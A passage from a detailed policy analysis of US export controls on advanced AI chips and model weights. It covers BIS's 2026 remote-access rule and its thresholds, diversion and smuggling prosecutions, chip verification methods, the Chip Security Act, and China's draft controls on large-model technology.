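BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the test still applied to the most powerful chips.

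BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise complied with the regulations to stop using or servicing their chips. It did not mention renting. An operator in Johor with Chinese tenants could reasonably have concluded that its business was safe for the time being.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is unusual wording for an agency's own rule, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

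The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a licence before sending AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the company knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing "to or for" companies from embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

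Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 H100s

An operator can therefore provide up to 757 H100s, or the same number of H200s, to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit.

| Chips provided to Chinese customers | Aggregate TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Yes |
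| 2,403 A100s | 11,995,776 | No |
| 4,000 A100s (the size of the 2024 tender) | 19,968,000 | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,583,200,000 | Yes, by a factor of about 130 |

A university that spends $28,000 on cloud time would stay well below this limit. A developer training a leading model would easily exceed it, since 758 chips are well under half of ChinaTalk's minimum cluster. Many large deployments that only run finished models would exceed it too.

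The regulations use the plural "companies", so several Chinese tenants in one building probably count together toward the limit. If so, an operator renting 80 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups would exceed it, although none of them could train much with 80 chips.

An exporter can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects suppliers to find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, not just where their ultimate parent is headquartered. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know that it needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight. The National Law Review (2026) instead calls the missing answer a red flag that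 the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

Even when suppliers need no licence, they must tell the recipient that it will need permission from BIS if it later uses the chips to serve restricted customers above the limit, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so an operator might get a licence to rent Tarn thousands of H100s, even though Tarn would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy one. BIS has not said what criteria it will apply. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the criteria among the rule's open questions, along with what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no licence.

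### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators need no licence under section 744.24 for computing they provide only for "commercial recommender systems", if they file a report with BIS. These are systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content to users. A system that chooses which shoes a shopping site displays would qualify, but a chatbot would not.

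ByteDance stands to gain the most from renting chips abroad. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform. This customer is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. A video platform needs a lot of computing to choose what each viewer sees next. The same Nvidia chips can train a language model, and an inspector could not tell the two uses apart by looking at the servers.

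McGuire, the critic of the H200 policy, warned on the ChinaTalk podcast that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". BIS could cite the repeated "exclusively" to reject that reading. A tenant that switched its chips to training at night would lose the exemption, but BIS would need logs or a cooperative operator to find out.

### The rule applied to hard cases

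Tarn, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, counts as Chinese under the rule because of its parent. If Tarn rents 500 of the 5,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre with no other Chinese customers, the operator stays below the limit. If it rents 1,000, the operator's suppliers need a licence.

Now suppose that the data centre has only 500 H100s and Tarn rents them all. The total is still below 12 million, but the older ultimate-parent test has no such threshold. BIS says that test also covers exports made on behalf of a Chinese company, for instance when the company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, where "primary" means using more than half of the computing. So, as BIS reads its regulations, a small data centre built for one Chinese tenant can need a licence even though a larger one renting out the same number of chips does not.

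An operator with 700 chips at each of two linked sites has about 11.1 million TPP per site, just under the limit, but 22.2 million in total. The operator has to add the two sites together if they are "linked data centers", and a digital link is enough for that. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

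If the sites are separate, the operator doesn't add their chips together, so Tarn's parent could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips at different sites could not exchange data fast enough. But it would work quite well for running a model, because each site could hold its own copy and answer its own users' requests. The linking test therefore restricts training more than use. Tarn's parent would still have to find ten operators with spare chips, and stay below half of the capacity at each to avoid falling under BIS's reading of the older test.

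An Indonesian company rents 2,000 H100s in Johor and trains a model for Tarn's Chinese parent, whose staff never log in. The rental is "for" a Chinese company, though not "to" one. In its introduction to the rule, BIS explains that the wording covers a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

The last of these could apply widely. Suppose an Australian developer rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and sells a general-purpose model to hundreds of companies, one of them Chinese. On a literal reading, the data centre is giving access to a customer that provides models to a Chinese company. BIS probably meant a firm that acts as a front or contractor, but neither the operator nor the chip supplier can be sure until BIS explains what it means by "providing".

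The rule also covers chips installed before it was issued. A Malaysian bank that bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 for its own use may keep using them. If it starts renting them all to Tarn, the law treats the change in end use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay in the same racks. The bank would then need a licence from BIS, even if it has never dealt with an American company. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

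### Were some of the rentals illegal all along?

BIS claims that some rentals already broke the law before November. It says in the rule's introduction that the 2023 test "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company receives the chips. BIS advises companies that read the test more narrowly to report themselves.

The text gives BIS some support, since "for an entity" is naturally broader than "to an entity". A contractor who builds a data centre to one tenant's specifications and rents all of it to that tenant could fairly be said to have bought the chips for the tenant.

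But BIS's own conduct counts against the claim. It had advised for years that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and in its May 2026 guidance on this test, it told operators nothing about rentals. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which would have been less urgent if it already had that power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". The *Toaster* article treats the claim as a retroactive ban.

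Companies that built a site mainly for one Chinese customer are the most exposed to BIS's reading. An operator with many tenants, none using more than half of its capacity, faces less risk. Operators applying for new licences also have to decide whether to mention old contracts, since the application itself may draw attention to them.

### Why BIS controls the chips and not the rental

BIS regulates the movement of items. Renting out a chip sends the customer no item, so BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip itself. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent them to Chinese customers, and an operator needs one to change the use of chips it already has.

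The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that BIS could restrict foreign rentals through conditions on chip exports but had not historically done so. Such conditions let BIS act without waiting for Congress, but WilmerHale thinks they may stretch the law. If the rule effectively requires a licence to provide computing capacity, it regulates a service that a non-American company provides outside the United States.

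It also affects enforcement. BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Johor, so it threatens operators that carry on without a licence with "future export restrictions", meaning that they may not get more chips. This is a serious threat to a company that is still expanding and needs each new generation of Nvidia hardware, but a company that has finished building has less to lose, at least until its chips become outdated.

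The largest gap is in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment explains that a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. An operator in Virginia can therefore buy 10,000 H100s and rent them all to Tarn's parent without a licence under section 744.24, while an operator in Johor needs a licence for 758. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this, but BIS would have difficulty doing so with an export control.

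The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote access. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to tie the requirement to a shipment or a change of use. It could also defend its rules more easily in court. For now, an operator might argue that BIS lacks this authority because Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses the customer checks that cloud providers would have to make under the bill.

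The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). It will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, although it left the Virginia case open.

### Licences for five more countries

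BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where almost any buyer of advanced AI chips needs a licence, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur, for example, now needs a licence for an H100 server even if no Chinese company will ever use it. The list now covers about 45 countries. The United Arab Emirates gets separate, more favourable treatment.

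Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month who received which chips, how many, and where they went. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor without these licences, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for each purchase and wait. But if Microsoft rented more than 757 of those H100s to Chinese customers, section 744.24 would apply to it as well.

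When BIS reviews an application, it will consider how well the buyer's country enforces export controls and how closely that country works with American officials. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, a lower export control status or new licence requirements. This gives the governments of the five countries a reason to police their data centres, because local companies' access to chips now partly depends on it.

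### How operators and lenders responded

Some companies acted before the rule came out. Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Chinese developers, meanwhile, hurried to secure overseas capacity while they still could.

Lenders were the first to become cautious after the rule. Bankers began reassessing a plan to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, would use to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that a refused or delayed licence can hold up the project, cut off the customer's payments and reduce the value of the collateral, all at once. The chips are the collateral in many such loans, and a lender that repossesses them would need its own permission to sell them to some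 buyers.

Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, found that investors in Johor had become more selective but were not leaving. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen".

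That last figure probably overstates the loss. The same source said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients, because locking in the price was worth more to them than the penalty for not using it. Some of this capacity might never have been built anyway.

Operators that want to keep Chinese customers can apply for licences, reduce those customers' share, or separate them physically and digitally from other customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separation. This would stop a Chinese tenant's chips at one site from being added to those at another, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency of running all its sites as one pool.

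Colocation companies are in a harder position because they provide the building, power and cooling, while their tenants own the servers and may rent them to others. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that these operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Most Malaysian operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients. These agreements may have to change under the new rule, because a supplier can't easily tell whether an operator that doesn't answer its questions lacks the information or is withholding it.

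Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that some Chinese customers are exploring renting elsewhere, from data centres in the United States and Europe, through local entities without obvious ties to China. In Europe this would work only if the customers hid those ties, because section 744.24 applies there too. The insiders also doubted that Chinese developers could find clusters large enough to train new models.

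### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Malaysia has more at stake than its neighbours. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, over a third of all approved investment. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all sectors, at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at about RM38 billion each. The government therefore has strong reasons to keep both the US government and Chinese investors content.

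Malaysia chose to comply with the US rule. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify the rule and planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once the requirements were official, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia also told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed or its affiliates. The United States had just put Megaspeed, a Singapore chip customer, on the Entity List.

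Malaysia had already begun tightening its own rules in July 2026, when it added requirements for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. On 12 November, days before BIS acted, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls.

The government does not yet know how many Chinese customers the country's data centres have, because it never required operators to report them. It expects to introduce a data centre bill in Parliament in 2027, but operators with large Chinese customers need their American licences by mid-February. So for the first few months BIS will depend mostly on what operators and chip suppliers find out themselves.

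The economic damage may be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the country's growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case. That case assumes six months of disruption at data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Malaysia's economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Amir also argued that mostly Western companies run the country's largest data centres and use much of the capacity themselves.

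Singapore is on the same list of five countries, so its companies need the same licences. Its authorities were already working with American officials on chip export enforcement, including a joint investigation of Megaspeed.

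## Diversion: how much hardware reaches buyers it may not reach

A restricted chip in a Chinese data centre may be there legally. Tarn's parent in Shenzhen might own A800s bought in early 2023, when they needed no licence, and H200s that Nvidia shipped under licence in 2026. It might also rent H100s in Johor that never enter China. A dealer diverts chips if, for example, it orders H100s on papers that name a Malaysian customer, then sends them to Shenzhen without the licence that American law requires.

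Inspecting a chip often doesn't reveal whether it was sold lawfully. In December 2026 CNBC reported that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, had used 16 A800s to train an image-analysis model. Nvidia replied that it had sold no A800s since 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. It is unclear when Chang Guang bought the chips, but if it did so before BIS tightened its limits in late 2023, the sale was probably lawful.

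### The criminal cases

In most of the American cases, an intermediary buys servers in the United States, false papers list an end user in a place where exports need no licence, and the servers go on to China. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

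The table gives the main cases.

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports, October 2024 to May 2025 | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Tens of millions of dollars of AI chips, October 2022 to July 2025 | Charges against two people in August 2025 |
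| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion of servers bought through a company in South-east Asia, at least $510 million of them diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Orders in the name of Thai companies | An attempt to buy 750 servers for about $170 million | Charges against three people in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers, 2023 to 2024 | Arrest of the owner in October 2026 |

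Only the Houston sum is supported by guilty pleas from the case's central figures. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes more than $50 million in transfers from China that helped pay for the scheme. Some of the hardware never arrived because investigators seized over $50 million of chips in the same operation. Prosecutors also charged two other men, but the pleas don't establish their guilt.

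In the ALX case, investigators compared shipping and payment records. The company had sent at least 21 shipments to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia, but its payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China and none came from those firms, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The Earthmade indictment also relies on bank records and emails. Earthmade's owner allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, while some of the servers went to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Shipments to those two countries needed no licence at the time, so BIS received no applications that would have let it check the supposed customers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for most buyers there, so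 BIS will now receive applications for them.

The New York case is the largest. The US Department of Justice alleges that servers worth $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants include a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who denies the charges. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant, and that Super Micro said the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

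Manufacturers sometimes stop a suspicious order. The Daily Signal reports that the purchases in the name of Thai companies had apparently fallen through by February 2024, and that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted the authorities. These purchases, worth $170 million, therefore don't belong in a count of diverted hardware.

Other governments prosecute too. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China.

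The penalties so far look small compared with the money involved. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The owner of Hao Global faced up to ten years.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, could matter more than all of these cases together, but prosecutors haven't charged it. It became South-east Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's review of trade records found that the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

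That figure measures purchases. Megaspeed rented much of the hardware to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Chips in a rented data centre outside China haven't been smuggled, but if Alibaba was the main user, Megaspeed might still have broken the 2023 ultimate-parent test, as BIS reads it, without moving any chips to China. The public evidence doesn't show whether it moved any.

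The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list a month later, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit Apex is reportedly among the six, called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

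Publicity seems to have hastened the listing. Two weeks earlier, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that the Commerce Department had not yet listed Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry.

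McGuire argues that the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from getting Nvidia chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to many more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission therefore probably matters only for weaker chips. For advanced chips, the listing does matter, because it replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

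### How many chips

Court cases give a lower bound on how much hardware is diverted. The four cases in which hardware allegedly left the country involve about $1 billion in total. That would buy roughly 28,000 H100s at about $35,000 each, including each chip's share of the server. This price is based on the Earthmade indictment, in which 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million, and assumes the usual eight chips per server.

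The Financial Times reached a similar sum for a much shorter period. It estimated from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025 (cited in Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026, *5G CATS*). CNAS, which tried to include undetected smuggling, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

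The last column compares these with legal supply, using the nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the US government approved for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* describes the licensing data behind that number. The periods don't match, so the shares only indicate scale.

| Estimate | Period | Diverted chips | Relative to 900,000 approved chips |
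|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | October 2022 to July 2025 | About 28,000 | 3% |
| Financial Times | Three months to July 2025 | About 28,000 | 3% |
| CNAS, median | 2024 | 140,000 | 16% |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Prosecutors count hardware they can trace to particular people, and the Financial Times could count only the sales it found evidence of. CNAS had to guess at the rest, which is why its range is so wide.

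The Financial Times figure may be low, judging by the Super Micro charges. Prosecutors allege that one network diverted $510 million of servers in about three weeks, around the start of the three months that figure covers. If so, either this network accounted for a very large part of all smuggling or the total was well above $1 billion.

The smuggled share also depends on how much China can buy legally at the time. Smuggled chips worth $1 billion a quarter would have been 20 times Nvidia's H20 sales (about $50 million) in the quarter after the three months the Financial Times covered. The same amount would be about 42 percent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026.

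Counting the world's chips and looking for missing ones doesn't narrow the range much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these are probably in lawful use, but 140,000 smuggled chips would be less than 1 percent of the world total and could easily go unnoticed among them.

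Megaspeed is the largest uncertainty. At $35,000 a chip, its purchases would amount to about 130,000 H100s. If investigators showed that a quarter of them had gone to China, the total in the court cases would more than double.

### Inspections, registries and return requests

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls rely on someone being able to detect diversion after a sale, but provide no way to do it. The most obvious way is to visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the export records, but BIS's records show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in a building now. Visits also take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reserving them for high-risk exports.

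Inspectors can also be fooled. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. Counting boxes and labels therefore proves little. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing that the equipment works and, ideally, using a chip's built-in cryptographic key to verify its identity. Inspection by video would cost less but is easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed.

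With a registry of serial numbers and owners, inspectors would know which chips to look for, though the registry alone would not locate them. BIS could also use it to pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. If an operator has moved 5 percent of its chips elsewhere, 59 random requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip it can't produce (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). If it has moved only 1 percent, BIS needs about 300 requests for the same chance.

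Avellar and Grunewald think this would add little to ordinary maintenance. They cite an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia chips a year, a rate equal to nine chips a year in a fleet of 2,000. But 59 requests to such a fleet would mean removing more than six times as many chips as that. BIS could reduce the burden by spreading its requests over a whole country's chips, but it would then learn less about any one operator. BIS would also need secure storage and trained staff at the embassies.

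### Location by signal delay

The cheapest continuous check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with its own key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. A chip whose reply reaches a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, so it could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

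A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that hasn't been moved can also reply late on a busy network. The verifier has to allow extra time for such delays, and a smuggler can use that allowance to hide distance. In simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile link, Rajaraman and colleagues found that replies from unmoved chips varied by about 39 milliseconds. By their formula, that could hide a detour of 3,900 kilometres, enough to reach Shenzhen from Singapore. Their own design, which puts a special 5G radio inside the chip's package, cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, equivalent to 260 kilometres. But they simulated a single device on an otherwise idle cell, and the design needs new hardware.

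Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the simpler version would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The top of that range would buy only about 355 H100s. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips.

The method can't locate a chip on a ship or in a warehouse, because the chip has to be switched on and connected. The cases above mostly involve servers that allegedly went to China before anyone installed them at the declared site. To catch those, officials would have to investigate when registered chips fail to connect. If the registry lists 27 servers in Kuala Lumpur and none has connected after a few months, someone should visit. This would work only if owners had to connect their chips or explain why they hadn't.

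### What Nvidia objects to

For years Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips, and blamed a supply chain in which chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although it was still investigating.

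The law partly supports this defence. Nvidia sells through server makers and distributors, who often sell to smaller resellers, and Nvidia isn't liable for a later resale unless it knew about the diversion or ignored warning signs. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections of shipments. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company".

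Nvidia also argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile, because the company doesn't service or support diverted systems. That must make them harder to run, but the size of the alleged shipments suggests that many buyers accept the inconvenience.

Nvidia has objected most strongly to hardware "kill switches". The Decoder reported in August 2025 that the company was resisting political calls for them. The objection applies to the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, in which a chip stops computing when it fails to renew a short-lived permission, but not to a location check that disables nothing.

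Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Huang also told senators about Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Nvidia's existing fleet-management software can help an honest operator find stolen chips, but it is voluntary and removable, so a dishonest operator will not use it.

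### What Beijing objects to

China's government does not accept that Washington may decide where the chips go. After the November 2026 rule, its Commerce Ministry warned of damage to trade rules and semiconductor supply chains, and hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

Nvidia objects to tracking partly because a tracking requirement might reduce its legal sales in China, whether or not it reduces smuggling. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Chinese officials could cite the same concern to turn away licensed H200s.

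### The Chip Security Act

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips have location verification before they are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. Any technique that is "feasible and appropriate" would qualify, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned of diversion or tampering. Commerce and the Defense Department would study further security mechanisms and could later require them, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

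The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed from lawmakers to enter the final version, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill isn't law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

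The Act would do little about hardware already abroad. Under the 2025 wording, an H100 in Malaysia would need location verification only when someone next transferred or reexported it, and a smuggler wouldn't report that transfer. The first results would come from new chips, once enough were in use for a missing one to stand out.

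## Model weights as a controlled item

Model weights can be downloaded from another country, while smuggled chips have to be physically shipped. One of Alibaba's largest models has about 2.4 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fit on a single hard drive, and Tarn could download them over a one-gigabit connection in a little over five hours. The United States introduced the first export control on model weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026 without having enforced it. China had proposed its own control a month before the American one ended.

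### What it means to control a file

Under an export control on model weights, whoever holds the file needs a licence before sending it to a foreign buyer, carrying it abroad on a drive or letting someone abroad download it. Officials have no shipment to inspect, so they depend on developers to obey the rule and protect the weights from theft.

Officials also have to define which files the controls cover. They can't identify a model by its exact weights, because the weights change whenever a developer trains it a little further, and a user can round them to save memory and still have much the same model. So governments have mostly described models by the amount of compute used to train them. China would also use their size and ranking.

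A developer can copy some of a stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Tarn could buy access to an American model, collect millions of answers and train its coding assistant on them without any weights crossing a border. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. In his view, it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

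### Entry 4E091 of the AI Diffusion Rule

Entry 4E091 on the American control list, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology, covered the weights of models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100 chips would need about 97 days to perform 10^26 operations. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence would need more than ten years at the same rate.

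The threshold came from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and California also used it in its AI safety law, SB 53 (ChinaTalk, 2026). A rough threshold is good enough for determining which developers have to report to the government, which was its purpose in the executive order, but the export rule used it to determine who had to ask permission.

The licence requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and its close allies. BIS left out two groups of models:

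- open-weight models, because their weights were already "published";
- closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

BIS justified the first exclusion by judging that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The second follows from the first, since a buyer who couldn't get a closed model could download a better one. But the second exclusion also meant that a developer anywhere could free a class of closed models from the control by publishing a stronger model.

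The entry covered some models that no American had worked on. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that weights came under American export controls if the developer trained the model on US-controlled hardware. Suppose Tarn had trained a model in Singapore on H100s, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have needed a licence from BIS to send the weights to its parent in Shenzhen. But it could have posted the weights publicly without a licence, and its parent could then have downloaded them.

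CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw this as an incentive for countries in the rule's middle tier (neither close allies nor embargoed) to turn to open-source AI. The incentive was probably weak for a company that makes its money selling access to its model, since publishing the weights would give its product away. It was stronger for a government or state-funded laboratory that mainly wanted independence from the United States.

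The November 2026 rule deleted the entry for model weights, but some controls remain. Unpublished weights held by Americans still count as software or technology, so the rules on embargoed countries and companies on restricted-party lists can apply to them. The Commerce Department can also still impose a licence requirement by letter.

### The three tests in China's draft

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of those 23, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence.

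One of the licence entries covers the core technology of large models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model falls under it by meeting any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (for this purpose, another word for weights);
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

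Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, the model's design, and methods for speeding up training or use. Tarn's parent could therefore need a licence even if it sent its engineers in Singapore only the training code for such a model.

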